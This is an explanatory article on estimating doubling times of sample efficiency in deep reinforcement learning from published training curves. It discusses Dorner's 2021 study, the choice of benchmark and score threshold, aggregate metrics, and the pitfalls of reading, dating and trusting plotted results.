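# Extrapolating progress in reinforcement learning from noisy training curves

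## What a sample-efficiency trend is and why forecasters want one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most such programs need a great deal of practice, but the amount needed to reach a given level of skill has fallen over the years. A sample-efficiency trend is an estimate of how fast it has fallen. Forecasters usually state it as a doubling time, meaning the time it takes for the required practice to halve. Practice is nearly free in a video game but expensive on a physical robot, so forecasters use the trend to help estimate when this kind of learning might become affordable outside simulators. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) estimated such trends for video games and simulated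 robots, and explained why one should hesitate to extend them.

### Learning to play Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play Breakout and six other Atari games from screen images, using a method they named DQN (deep Q-network). At each step, the learning program, called the agent, receives the last few screen images, picks a joystick action the game allows, and gets a reward equal to the change in the game score. Each step is one sample. Each action usually lasts four frames, so 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames, and publications count samples in either unit.

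The network starts with random weights, and the agent at first presses buttons at random. DQN stores what happened at each step and repeatedly uses these stored steps to adjust the network. Each update moves the network's estimate of the future reward from an action closer to the reward that followed plus the estimate for the next screen. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. That schedule is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Others are the learning rate and the number of stored steps in each update (32 for DQN). Mnih and colleagues used the same hyperparameters on all seven games, except that the agent received every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval.

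A run is one complete training from a fresh random start. Two runs of the same algorithm differ because their starting weights and random actions differ. To draw a training curve, researchers pause a run at intervals, let the agent play for a while, and plot its average score against the number of samples used so far. Mnih and colleagues described their curves for Breakout and Seaquest as "quite noisy". A small change to the network can send the agent into quite different parts of the game, which makes the average score jump up or down.

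To measure sample efficiency from such a curve, one fixes a score threshold, say 100 points in Breakout, and finds the number of samples at which the curve reaches it. Dorner defines the sample efficiency of an algorithm, for a given task and score, as 1/S, where S is that number of samples. If one algorithm reaches 100 points after 4 million frames and a later one after 2 million, sample efficiency has doubled. The score itself would be harder to interpret, since twice as many points in Breakout may not mean playing twice as well.

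Comparing several games requires a common scale. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the usual one, the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On Breakout, Mnih and colleagues reported scores of 1.2 for random play, 31 for a human expert and 168 for DQN, so DQN's gain over random play was about 560% of the human's. On Seaquest, the three scores were 110, 28,010 and 1,705, which gives about 6%. Across all seven games, the mean is 143% and the median is 53%, and Breakout alone accounts for more than half of the mean. Dorner preferred the median for this reason, and because more papers had published training curves for it.

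### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare algorithms. The main one here is a suite of 57 Atari games, run in a simulator called the Arcade Learning Environment. The suite grew from seven games in 2013 to 49 in 2015, and later to 57. An algorithm normally learns each game separately. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a DQN trained for one game could not play another well.

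Atari 100k uses 26 of these games and allows the agent only 100,000 steps in each, about two hours of play. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) selected the 26 by excluding games on which neither its own method nor an existing algorithm, Rainbow, scored better than chance within that budget. Researchers still use these games to compare sample-efficient algorithms, as *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) notes.

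The remaining two benchmarks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, have continuous control tasks, in which the agent sets the forces at the joints of a simulated body instead of pressing buttons. Both use the physics engine MuJoCo. Gym is a popular toolkit with tasks such as HalfCheetah, where a two-legged "cheetah" must run forward. Many of these tasks come from a set of 31 that *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) introduced because the field had no standard test of this kind. Each Gym task has its own scoring scale. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) offers similar tasks with a common scale: the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so every score falls between 0 and 1,000. It too is still used, and *V-Simba* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark.

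Control tasks are either state-based or pixel-based. In state-based tasks, the agent receives data on the body's position and movement directly from the simulator. In pixel-based tasks, it receives only images and has to work out the position from them, which generally takes more samples.

### What a forecaster does with a doubling time

A single Atari simulator can produce more than 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the original console, and researchers can run many simulators at once. They have made full use of this. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion a few years later, a factor of 450. At the console's 60 frames a second that is a move from about 39 days of play to more than 47 years. (Dorner's text has 38.6 hours for the first figure, where the arithmetic gives days.)

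Scores rose over the same period, but part of the rise came from training on more samples. The best median score on Atari doubled about every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and about every 23 months among results limited to 200 million frames. Dorner interprets this to mean that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, but notes that the slopes are uncertain because there are few data points. A forecaster who looked only at scores would overestimate progress in any setting where samples are scarce.

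Robotics is such a setting. Robots cannot run a hundred times faster than real time, they break, and someone has to reset them after a failure. Suppose a robot needs 50 million actions to learn a task, which is the number of steps in 200 million Atari frames. At ten actions a second, that would take 58 days of unbroken operation. Few firms would pay for that, though they might well pay for a day.

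A doubling time turns the gap into a date. If sample efficiency doubles every D months, then after t months

samples needed = samples needed now / 2^(t/D)

With D = 11 months, the number of samples falls by a factor of 2^(12/11), or about 2.1, in one year, and by 2^(60/11), or about 44, in five. After five years, the robot's 58 days of training become about 32 hours. The formula also gives the wait until training fits into a single day, which is 5.9 doublings, or a little over five years. With D = 18 months, the wait would be almost nine years.

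Dorner mentions several groups who could use such an estimate, including researchers who study the future of employment and the malicious use of AI. They would all be assuming a rate measured on simulated tasks carries over to physical ones, and there is little data to check this. Benchmarks on real robots existed in 2021, but hardly anyone had used them. Of the 31 publications that cited one such benchmark, only one reported a result on it.

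### Earlier measurements of algorithmic progress

Researchers were measuring how fast algorithms improve before they applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered records from logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Where she could, she subtracted an estimate of faster hardware's contribution from the total improvement. She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had improved by about 50 Elo points (the usual chess rating) a year over four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that.

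Grace called the data noisy and thought many of the estimates overstated typical progress, because people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. Her satisfiability data support this. Solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in competitions, but surveys of problems chosen after the fact showed much faster progress. Any trend drawn from popular benchmarks may be biased in the same way, and Dorner, who chose tasks partly for their popularity, acknowledges this.

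Computer scientists judge progress on classic problems such as sorting mainly by efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied the same idea to neural networks by holding performance constant and measuring how far the cost fell. Dorner's method is similar, with samples as the cost, though he credits the proposal to a 2019 paper by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. Their yardstick was AlexNet, a network from 2012 that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. They trained a series of later image classifiers and stopped the clock when each one matched AlexNet's accuracy, 79.1% on the ImageNet collection when the correct label need only be among the network's five best guesses. The computation required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which they express as a halving every 16 months. (That the factor equals the one in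 the five-year example above is a coincidence.)

Hernandez and Brown ran the training themselves, so they could see how much the measured gain depended on details. A smoother learning-rate schedule often raised a model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful difference to final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If its developers had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold. The rate of improvement also varied between fields, with efficiency in machine translation rising 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown declined to say how far any of these trends would continue.

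*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later estimated the doubling time for image classification at about 9 months, using a statistical model of accuracy, computation and publication year. The 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months. It includes the 16-month figure, but its ends differ by a factor of seven, even though image classification is one of the best-documented tasks in machine learning.

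### Dorner's 2021 study

Dorner, at ETH Zurich, asked the same question about samples: how fast has the number an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score been falling? Others had compared a new algorithm with one or two predecessors, but Dorner knew of no systematic study of sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning.

Dorner began his search for data with papers he already knew. He then went through the top 30 Google Scholar results among papers citing each benchmark or its first major application, and repeated this for papers since 2019 and since 2020 to avoid missing recent work. Finally, he added every publication that the collected papers cited for comparable results, repeating this until he found no new ones. For Atari, the search produced usable training curves for thirteen algorithms.

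Dorner took the sample counts from published training curves rather than rerunning the algorithms, because results in reinforcement learning are notoriously hard to reproduce and he judged the effort too large for so many papers. This is the main difference from Hernandez and Brown, and much of the uncertainty in his results comes from it. A published curve shows how an algorithm did with the settings its developers chose, usually for a high final score. The same algorithm might have needed far fewer samples if they had tuned it to learn quickly.

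For each paper, Dorner recorded the lowest sample count published up to that date, whether or not that paper had achieved it. He fitted an exponential curve to these points, so long periods without improvement slow the estimated trend. Other fitting methods usually changed the result only slightly.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Scores at which Dorner compared algorithms | Doubling time of sample efficiency |
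|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games | Pixels | Median scores of four earlier algorithms | 10 to 18 months |
| Five MuJoCo tasks in OpenAI Gym | Simulator state | Two thresholds per task | 5 to 24 months (average 11) |
| Four DeepMind Control Suite tasks | Pixels | Three thresholds per task | 4 to 9 months (average 5) |

The 11-month figure in the worked example is Dorner's estimate for Atari, with DQN's score as the threshold. Other thresholds gave different rates, and the differences matter when extrapolating. Over five years, a doubling time of 10 months reduces the samples needed by a factor of 64, while a doubling time of 18 months reduces them by a factor of only 10.

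The fastest rates, for pixel-based control, are also the least certain. The Control Suite dated only from 2018, so the trend rested on less than three years of results. Dorner shows that if the trend continued, an agent would reach a score of 400 on Walker Walk, a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, from a single sample within six and a half years. Learning to walk from one step of experience is almost certainly impossible, so the exponential trend has to break down before then, at least on tasks that already need few samples.

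Dorner gives further reasons why the past rate might not hold. Commercial use of robots that learn could speed up progress by strengthening the incentive to save samples. But if much of the measured gain came from tuning hyperparameters and little from better algorithms, progress could slow as the returns to tuning diminish. He concludes that readers should take the trends "with a grain of salt" because they cover a short period and rest on noisy data.

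He proposed instead to repeat the study with reproduced runs, tuning each algorithm's hyperparameters for sample efficiency. He conceded that this would take a lot of time, as many of the leading algorithms had no verified open-source code, and suggested starting with a subset that was easy to reproduce or had done well in his comparison. Even a smaller experiment on how far tuning alone reduces the samples needed would help. He also asked researchers to state how many samples their final algorithm took to reach the scores that earlier papers had used, so that forecasters would not have to read the number off a plot.

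## Choosing the task, the score threshold and the measure

There are two ways to measure progress in sample efficiency. A fixed-score measure, which Dorner used to estimate doubling times, counts the samples each algorithm needs to reach the same score. A fixed-sample measure compares the scores that algorithms reach with the same number of samples. Atari 100k is a fixed-sample benchmark, since every agent gets 100,000 steps. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) raised the combined Atari 100k score of an algorithm named BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster) from 84% to 96% of human level by averaging the estimates of five copies.

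The size of that improvement is hard to judge, because some points are harder to earn than others. Dorner therefore preferred to fix the score and compare the number of samples needed to reach it, since halving that number has a plain meaning. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives an example from StarPilot, a shooting game in which the agent earns one point per enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more.

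One can sometimes convert a fixed-sample result into a fixed-score one. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* did so by counting the steps that two established algorithms, Rainbow and PPO, needed to match the score its own method reached after 100,000 steps. In a few games, they needed more than ten times as many.

Fixing the score excludes any algorithm that never reaches the threshold, because it has no sample count. Dorner's series for each threshold therefore starts with the first publication to reach it, so a high threshold gives a short series with few algorithms. Nearly every algorithm passes a very low threshold early in training, which leaves little room for improvement. Dorner chose tasks of moderate difficulty partly to avoid both problems.

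### How the threshold changes the trend

In Hopper, one of the Gym control tasks, a one-legged figure has to hop forward. Dorner found that the samples needed to score 1,000 halved every 24 months, while the samples needed to score 3,000 halved every 8 months. Over five years, the first rate would reduce the samples needed 6-fold and the second 181-fold. Training that takes a robot 58 days today would then take about ten days at the first rate and under eight hours at the second.

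| Gym task | Score thresholds | Doubling times (months) | Reduction in samples if the trend held for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 and 3,000 | 24 and 8 | 6-fold and 181-fold |
| Ant | 1,000 and 3,000 | 16.4 and 11.6 | 13-fold and 36-fold |
| Walker2D | 1,000 and 3,000 | 14.6 and 10.9 | 17-fold and 45-fold |
| HalfCheetah | 2,000 and 6,000 | 8.8 and 7.3 | 113-fold and 298-fold |
| Humanoid | 2,000 and 6,000 | 6.5 and 4.8 | about 600-fold and 5,800-fold |

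The higher threshold gives the faster trend on all five tasks. One possible reason is that the first algorithm to reach a difficult score often only just reaches it, near the end of a long run, so later algorithms have plenty of room to improve. Missing data may also explain part of the difference, because Dorner left out some possible records at the lower thresholds for HalfCheetah and Ant when he could not read them off the plots.

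The pattern does not hold elsewhere. On Atari, the doubling time is 11 months at DQN's median score and 10 months at that of Double DQN, a later version. It rises to 15 months at the score of Dueling DQN and 18 months at that of C51, which are stronger still. The 18-month figure is weak because the record at C51's score changed only once in three years. On Cheetah Run, in the DeepMind Control Suite, the doubling time rises from 3.7 months at a score of 400 to 9.2 months at 800. On the other three Control Suite tasks, changing the threshold shifts the doubling time by less than a month.

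A forecaster therefore cannot correct for the choice of threshold by adjusting the trend in a known direction. It is better to decide what skill level the application needs before looking at any trend, choose the threshold closest to it, and publish the results for other thresholds too.

### Why crossing curves make this unavoidable

The choice of score threshold matters because training curves have different shapes, and some of them cross. It would not matter if each new algorithm needed the same fraction of its predecessor's samples at every score. The new training curve would then be the old one shifted to the left when samples are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

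Suppose an algorithm reaches 1,000 points after 100,000 steps and 3,000 points after 2 million. Sixteen months later, researchers publish another that takes 200,000 steps to reach 1,000 points but only 500,000 to reach 3,000. The record for reaching 3,000 points has fallen by a factor of four, so sample efficiency at that threshold has doubled every 8 months, while the record for 1,000 points has not changed. Both results are correct, and more precise data would not make them agree.

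LASER, an Atari algorithm from 2019, has an unusually straight training curve, whereas most curves rise quickly and then flatten. Dorner found that it scored well at 200 million frames but did not reduce the number of frames needed to reach the score thresholds he used, so it counts as progress on a fixed-sample measure at that length but not on his fixed-score measure.

Curves can cross more than once. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, compared a larger and a smaller network trained with the same learning algorithm on Craftax, a game of fighting and exploration. The larger network did better with a training budget of 10^14 arithmetic operations, worse with 3 × 10^14, and better again with 10^15. The researchers suspect that the agents were switching skills at the middle budget. Agents first learned to fight, then learned to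 enter the dungeon and stopped fighting. This required no extra capacity, and the smaller network had the advantage because it could process more samples for the same computation. The study plotted performance against computation, but switching skills could produce the same kind of crossing on a plot against samples.

### Plotting score against samples

A plot of score against samples shows both measures. A horizontal line at a chosen score shows how many samples each algorithm needs to reach it, and a vertical line at a chosen number of samples shows the score each algorithm reaches. Dorner made such a plot for Atari, with both axes logarithmic, and drew a Pareto front for each year. Each front connects the results that no other result beats on both score and samples.

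The front advanced unevenly. It hardly moved in 2016. In 2018 it extended towards large sample budgets, as researchers ran many copies of a game in parallel. In 2019 it also advanced a lot among agents trained on few samples. However, the two results from that year that used the fewest samples came from Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm, with new hyperparameters. Dorner took them as a sign of renewed interest in small budgets more than of new ideas. A doubling time for a single score threshold would not show most of these changes.

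The plot also helps to explain why the record median score doubled about every 12 months without a limit on frames, but only about every 23 months at 200 million frames. A fixed budget confines the record to one vertical line, whereas researchers with no limit can also move right along the curves by training on more frames.

Neither figure is directly comparable with the 11-month doubling time of sample efficiency at DQN's score. The relation between them depends on how steeply scores rise with samples. If the score grows in proportion to samples^k, and the samples needed for a given score halve every D months, then

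time for the score at a fixed budget to double = D / k

With D = 11 months, a result of 23 months implies that k is about 0.48, so an agent needs roughly four times the samples to double its score. The conversion is rough because training curves flatten and Dorner measured the two rates at different scores. But it shows how the same progress can look half as fast when measured in scores.

### Combining scores from many games

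An Atari threshold applies to a combination of human-normalised scores from many games, and how they are combined affects the trend. Suppose an agent scores 0, 0, 20, 40, 60, 160, 320 and 1,800% on eight games. A later agent matches it on six of them and scores 30% on the two where the first scored 0%. The median stays at 50%, while the mean rises from 300% to 307.5%.

| Aggregate | Calculation | Earlier agent | Later agent |
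|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average all scores | 300% | 307.5% |
| Median | Average the two middle scores | 50% | 50% |
| Interquartile mean | Drop the lowest and highest quarter, average the rest | 70% | 72.5% |
| Capped mean | Count scores above 100% as 100%, then average | 52.5% | 60% |

A single easy game can dominate the mean, as Breakout did for DQN. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found two algorithms that scored more than 5,000% on James Bond. A score that high adds over 90 percentage points to an algorithm's mean across the paper's 55 games.

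The median avoids this problem but can hide poor scores on hard games. An agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without any effect on its median. Dorner acknowledged this limitation and noted that important work around 2020 aimed to exceed the human score on all 57 games, including the hardest. The median can also make progress look faster than it is. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) points out that researchers can raise it by tuning hyperparameters for the games near the middle, even if the mean falls.

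Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which they calculate over all runs on all games. It is less noisy than the median when there are few runs, and zeros on nearly half of the games pull it down sharply. Feigenbaum and colleagues used it for the scores of 84% and 96% above. But it discards the lowest quarter of runs, which on Atari 100k amounts to six or seven games. To measure progress on hard games, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall from human level (100% minus the capped mean). Ranking algorithms by this gap changed their order. Recent algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on the games where they were still below human level.

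The choice of aggregate can determine which algorithm holds the record. In the Atari 100k results of *NASDAQ* (2026), MR.Q has a much higher mean than the older algorithm SPR (91% against 65%) but a slightly lower median (40% against 42%). The interquartile mean can also rank algorithms differently from both the mean and the median. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) compared IMPALA with a variant, IMPALA-Macro, on 56 Atari games. The variant had a higher mean (1,801% against 1,655%) and median (236% against 233%) but a lower interquartile mean (269% against 317%).

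Older papers mostly published curves for the median, but Agarwal and colleagues have since plotted the interquartile mean against frames for several older algorithms and released the individual runs behind their results. A forecaster could use both to check whether a trend in the median also appears in other aggregates.

### Popular tasks and the move to Atari 100k

Dorner chose popular tasks because many researchers report results on them in roughly the same way. But researchers favour tasks where progress is fast, a bias already seen in Grace's data, so the trend is likely to be faster than on tasks chosen at random. Dorner expected that including other kinds of problem, such as games where the agent must explore for a long time before it finds any reward, would make the spread of doubling times even wider.

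The popularity of benchmarks also shifts over time. Dorner found no improvement on the full set of 57 games in 2020, and the record for sample efficiency there dated from 2018. Meanwhile, researchers interested in small budgets had begun to use the 26 games of Atari 100k. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) contrasts Atari 100k's budget of 100,000 steps with the conventional benchmark's 50 million. The games differ as well, and Feigenbaum and colleagues describe the 26 as not requiring advanced exploration or memory.

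Joining the two series would show progress that never happened. SPR's median of 42% is over the 26 games. If SPR played the other 31 no better than chance after 100,000 steps, its median over all 57 would be about 0%, because 31 of the 57 scores would be at that level. That assumption is plausible, since the benchmark leaves out games on which early algorithms did no better than chance. Dorner's Pareto plot mixes the two sets of games, since its results below 10 million frames cover only the 26. The safest course is to start a new series for Atari 100k and recalculate the older algorithms' scores on the same 26 games. If their scores for individual games are not available, someone has to run the algorithms again.

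### Intrinsic performance

Hilton and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for some points being harder to gain than others. It uses a "scalable model family", a set of networks that share a training method and differ only in size and amount of training computation. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least computation needed to train a network of any size in the family to the same score, averaged over repeated runs. Suppose reaching 10 points in StarPilot takes at least one unit of computation and reaching 20 points takes at least 1.3 units. An agent that scores 20 then has 1.3 times the intrinsic performance of one that scores 10, even though its score is twice as high.

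On this scale, a doubling has the same plain meaning as in Dorner's fixed-score measure. Training curves also become more regular. Across several games and a toy image-recognition task, Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I roughly followed

I^(−β) = (a/N)^p + (b/E)^q

where N is the number of parameters in the network, E is the number of samples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the curves. With unlimited samples, only the size of the network holds performance back, and with an unlimited network, only the samples do. They used the formula to estimate that an infinitely wide network would match their largest network's final StarPilot score with about half the samples.

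Intrinsic performance is hard to apply to old publications because it requires training the whole family of models. For StarPilot, Hilton and colleagues trained networks from 1/64 to eight times the default size, each on 200 million samples. They also had to smooth the curves and discard the earliest part of training. The resulting scale depends on the family, and a different learning algorithm could make the step from 10 to 20 points look larger or smaller.

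The scale also measures computation, which is the wrong unit when samples are the main expense. Hilton and colleagues show how to include both costs by making the total proportional to (N + M) × E, where N is the size of the network, E is the number of samples, and M is the size of a network that would cost as much to run as one sample costs to collect. If M is very large, as it might be for a robot, the total depends almost entirely on E.

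Intrinsic performance also cannot be used to predict scores that the family has never reached, since no known amount of training computation corresponds to them. Zheng and colleagues therefore used a version of the Elo rating from chess. They ran every agent on the same set of game levels, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, and calculated ratings from the wins. The best rating rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. A line fitted to budgets of up to 10^17 operations predicted a rating of 2,267 on Craftax at 10^19, and the agent they then trained reached 2,186. Average scores on Craftax did not fit such a line even for budgets of up to 10^17.

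An Elo rating ranks an agent only relative to the others in its league, so it does not measure whether a robot could do a particular job. Zheng and colleagues also tested only one learning algorithm, at different scales. Using their method to measure a historical trend would require running algorithms from several years against one another on the same levels.

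## Reading sample counts off published training curves

A published training curve is usually an image, so a forecaster has to measure the sample count on the plot. The forecaster finds a curve for the algorithm, works out what its axes count, marks the score threshold, finds where the curve first reaches it, and dates the result. Dorner did this for about forty algorithms, and the appendix to his study lists many cases where one of these steps failed.

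### Finding a curve

Some papers report only final scores. The Dueling DQN paper has no training curves, and Dorner could not obtain any for Ape-X or MuZero. MuZero reached a median score of 731% after 200 million frames in 2019, so leaving it out may make progress on Atari look slower than it was.

Later papers often plot older algorithms for comparison, and one can use those curves instead of the originals. Seven of Dorner's thirteen Atari curves, including those for DQN and C51, come from the paper that introduced Rainbow. Curves from one paper are easier to compare because the same team plotted them all the same way. But a mistake by that team can affect every curve, and the team may not have tuned the older algorithms well.

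A second-hand curve can also contradict the original. PlaNet is an algorithm that learns a model of its task from images and uses it to plan. In the original paper's plot for Cheetah Run, the 5% quantile is at about 600 points from roughly the millionth step onwards. Since 95% of the results were at least 600 and no score can be negative, the mean must have been at least 0.95 × 600 = 570. In the later paper on Dreamer, PlaNet's plotted mean stays below 524 for all 5 million steps, so the two papers must have had different results. PlaNet would reach a threshold of 550 points within about a million steps according to the original paper, but would need more than 5 million according to the Dreamer paper. Dorner used a third set of PlaNet results, from the paper on the SLAC algorithm.

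### Working out the units

Confusing steps with frames changes an Atari sample count by a factor of four. Suppose the record falls from 40 million frames to 10 million in 22 months, a doubling time of 11 months. If the later plot counts steps, its curve crosses the threshold at 2.5 million. A forecaster who mistakes those steps for frames will calculate a 16-fold improvement and a doubling time of 5.5 months. If instead the earlier plot counts steps and the later one counts frames, both curves cross at 10 million, and there seems to have been no progress.

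Dorner excluded the ACER algorithm from his Atari trend partly because its paper did not make clear what counted as a step. He had similar problems with the control tasks.

| Problem with the horizontal axis | Algorithm | What Dorner did |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear what a "step" is | ACER | Excluded it |
| Unclear what an "iteration" is | InfoBot, RBF policies | Excluded both |
| Unclear what a "learner step" is | A tree-search method by Grill and colleagues | Excluded it |
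| 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 take up different widths | ESAC | Excluded it |
| Counts episodes | Q-Prop, regularised CEM | Multiplied by 1,000 steps per episode |
| Probably in thousands, but not marked as such | SUNRISE on Finger Spin | Assumed thousands |

The last two rows required a guess. An episode in Gym normally lasts 1,000 steps, but some tasks can end it early, for example when the figure falls over. Multiplying the number of episodes by 1,000 then overstates the number of samples. For SUNRISE, Dorner noticed that without the factor of 1,000 the result would have been several orders of magnitude better than any before it, and that the paper did not mention such a breakthrough. Comparing each new reading with its neighbours is a quick check that will catch an error of a factor of 1,000, but it won't reliably catch a factor of four, because an improvement of that size is believable.

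Some samples may be missing from the axis. Later versions of the SLAC paper mention 10,000 steps of pretraining, and Dorner could not tell whether the sample counts in earlier versions included them. When he repeated the analysis with those steps added, no doubling time changed by more than 0.3 months.

### Marking the threshold and reading the crossing

A sample count can only be read from a plot that shows where the curve reaches the score threshold. Dorner could not read SUNRISE's sample count for 400 points on Walker Walk, or for 400 and 600 points on Finger Spin, because the plots cut off the lower part of the score axis. If a result missing for this reason would have set a record late in the period, the fitted trend underestimates the rate of progress.

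Sample counts are hardest to read for the fastest learners, because their curves cross low thresholds close to the left edge of the plot. Dorner could not get usable readings for MVE, STEVE or a variant of TD3 at 2,000 points on HalfCheetah. Suppose a plot 10 cm wide covers a million steps and can be read to within a millimetre, or 10,000 steps. A crossing at 500,000 steps is then accurate to 2%, but one at 20,000 could be anywhere from 10,000 to 30,000, a factor of three. Doubling times depend on ratios between sample counts, so reading errors matter most for the results that set recent records. A logarithmic axis avoids this problem, but few papers use one.

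The task may also have changed. Gym has released several versions of its control tasks, and many papers do not name the one they used. Dorner used results from version 1 up to the end of 2018, and results from version 2 or an unnamed version after that. One comparison of the versions found similar scores for a baseline algorithm on most tasks but not all. If a new version lets every algorithm reach the threshold with 20% fewer samples, the switch adds about a third of a doubling to the trend. In a two-year series with a true doubling time of 12 months, the estimate would fall to about 10 months. Marking the switch on the plot, as Dorner did, at least lets readers check whether the trend jumps there.

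### Dating the result

Dorner dated each result by the first version of the paper that contained it. When a revised paper had better results, as happened with TD3 and SLAC, he included both versions as separate points.

Results are harder to date when they come from old algorithms with new settings. DDPG, published in 2015, was the first method to reach 6,000 points on HalfCheetah, but only with settings tuned for the Q-Prop paper more than a year later. Dorner gave the result Q-Prop's date. If he had used DDPG's date, the series would have started earlier at the same sample count, and the trend would have been slower. In his plot of Atari scores against samples, he dated some 2019 runs to 2017 because they used a slightly simplified Rainbow with its original 2017 hyperparameters. Both dates mark when researchers first had the algorithm and the settings together.

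### First-crossing bias

Dorner recorded the point where a curve first reaches the threshold. Because curves fluctuate, a lucky evaluation can push the score over the threshold before average performance reaches it. He mentions that this adds some bias and noise, but does not estimate how much.

The size of the bias depends on how closely spaced the plotted points are and how many runs are averaged. Suppose an agent's expected score rises steadily and reaches the 100-point threshold at a million steps, and each plotted score differs from the expected score by random noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one point every 100,000 steps, the median first crossing is at a million steps. Plotting a point every 10,000 steps gives the noise ten times as many chances to push a score over the threshold early, and the median first crossing falls to about 800,000 steps. With the closer spacing,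 averaging five runs reduces the noise to 6.7 points and raises the median first crossing to about 940,000 steps.

Suppose 12 months later a new algorithm learns twice as fast and reaches 100 points on average after 500,000 steps. The true doubling time is 12 months, but the estimated doubling time depends on how each paper's curve was drawn.

| Earlier curve | Later curve | Typical readings (steps) | Estimated doubling time |
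|---|---|---|---|
| One run, a point every 10,000 steps | The same | 800,000 and 430,000 | 13.4 months |
| One run, a point every 10,000 steps | Average of five runs, same spacing | 800,000 and 480,000 | 16.3 months |
| Average of five runs, a point every 10,000 steps | One run, same spacing | 940,000 and 430,000 | 10.6 months |
| One run, a point every 100,000 steps | One run, a point every 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 and 430,000 | 9.9 months |

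When both papers use the same method, most of the bias cancels. A little remains because the faster algorithm passes fewer plotted points on its way to the threshold, so it has fewer chances to cross early. When the papers use different methods, the error can go in either direction. Smoothing can bias the comparison in a similar way. A running average over the last ten points removes much of the noise, but in this example it lags the true curve by 45,000 steps.

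A forecaster should record the number of runs, the spacing of the points and any smoothing along with each sample count. Noting the last point where the curve is below the threshold also helps. If the curve first crosses the threshold at 800,000 steps and is last below it at 1.1 million, those two numbers give a rough range for the true value. If the published curve was already smoothed, the range will be too narrow.

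### How far the curve itself can be trusted

Even a perfectly read curve describes only the runs used to draw it. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much Atari 100k results would change if researchers repeated their experiments. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on all 26 games, whereas most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game, and a few ten or twenty. DER and OTRainbow are versions of Rainbow adapted to train on few samples, while DrQ, CURL and SPR add further ways of learning from the screen images. With a variant of DrQ and another 100 runs of DER per game, the total was 18,200 training runs, which would take between 2,400 and 3,600 days on a single graphics processor.

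They then simulated smaller experiments by drawing random sets of runs from the 100 and calculating each set's median score. The medians varied so much that some published values were far from the expected value. With five runs, the 95% interval for the improvement of the DrQ variant over DER ran from 1 to 21 percentage points. For the improvement of SPR over DrQ, it ran from −9 to +18, so repeating the experiment could easily have reversed the order. The published medians ranked OTRainbow above DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better.

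Agarwal and colleagues also tested how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement. They compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. By the rough relation from the previous section, in which an agent needs four times the samples to double its score, a 25% higher score takes about 1.6 times the samples. At a doubling time of 11 months, that is more than seven months of progress.

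With few runs, the median is biased as well as noisy, meaning that it is wrong even on average. Suppose an agent's expected scores on three games are 10, 20 and 100%, so the true median is 20%. The first and last scores never vary, but on the middle game a run scores 0 or 40% with equal probability. With a single run, the median is 10% half of the time and 40% the other half, which averages 25%. A bad run on the middle game only lowers the median to 10%, because the first game's score then becomes the median, whereas a good run raises it all the way to 40%. For SPR, the average median from five runs differed from the average median from 100 runs by 3 percentage points, or about 36% of SPR's gain over the DrQ variant. The size and direction of the bias depend on the algorithm, so it does not cancel out when comparing algorithms.

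Researchers commonly assumed that 20 or 30 runs were enough. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on Atari 100k need about 50 to 100, more than most research groups can run. Fixing the seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, does not make scores reproducible. Two sets of DER runs with identical seeds had only weakly correlated scores, because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable.

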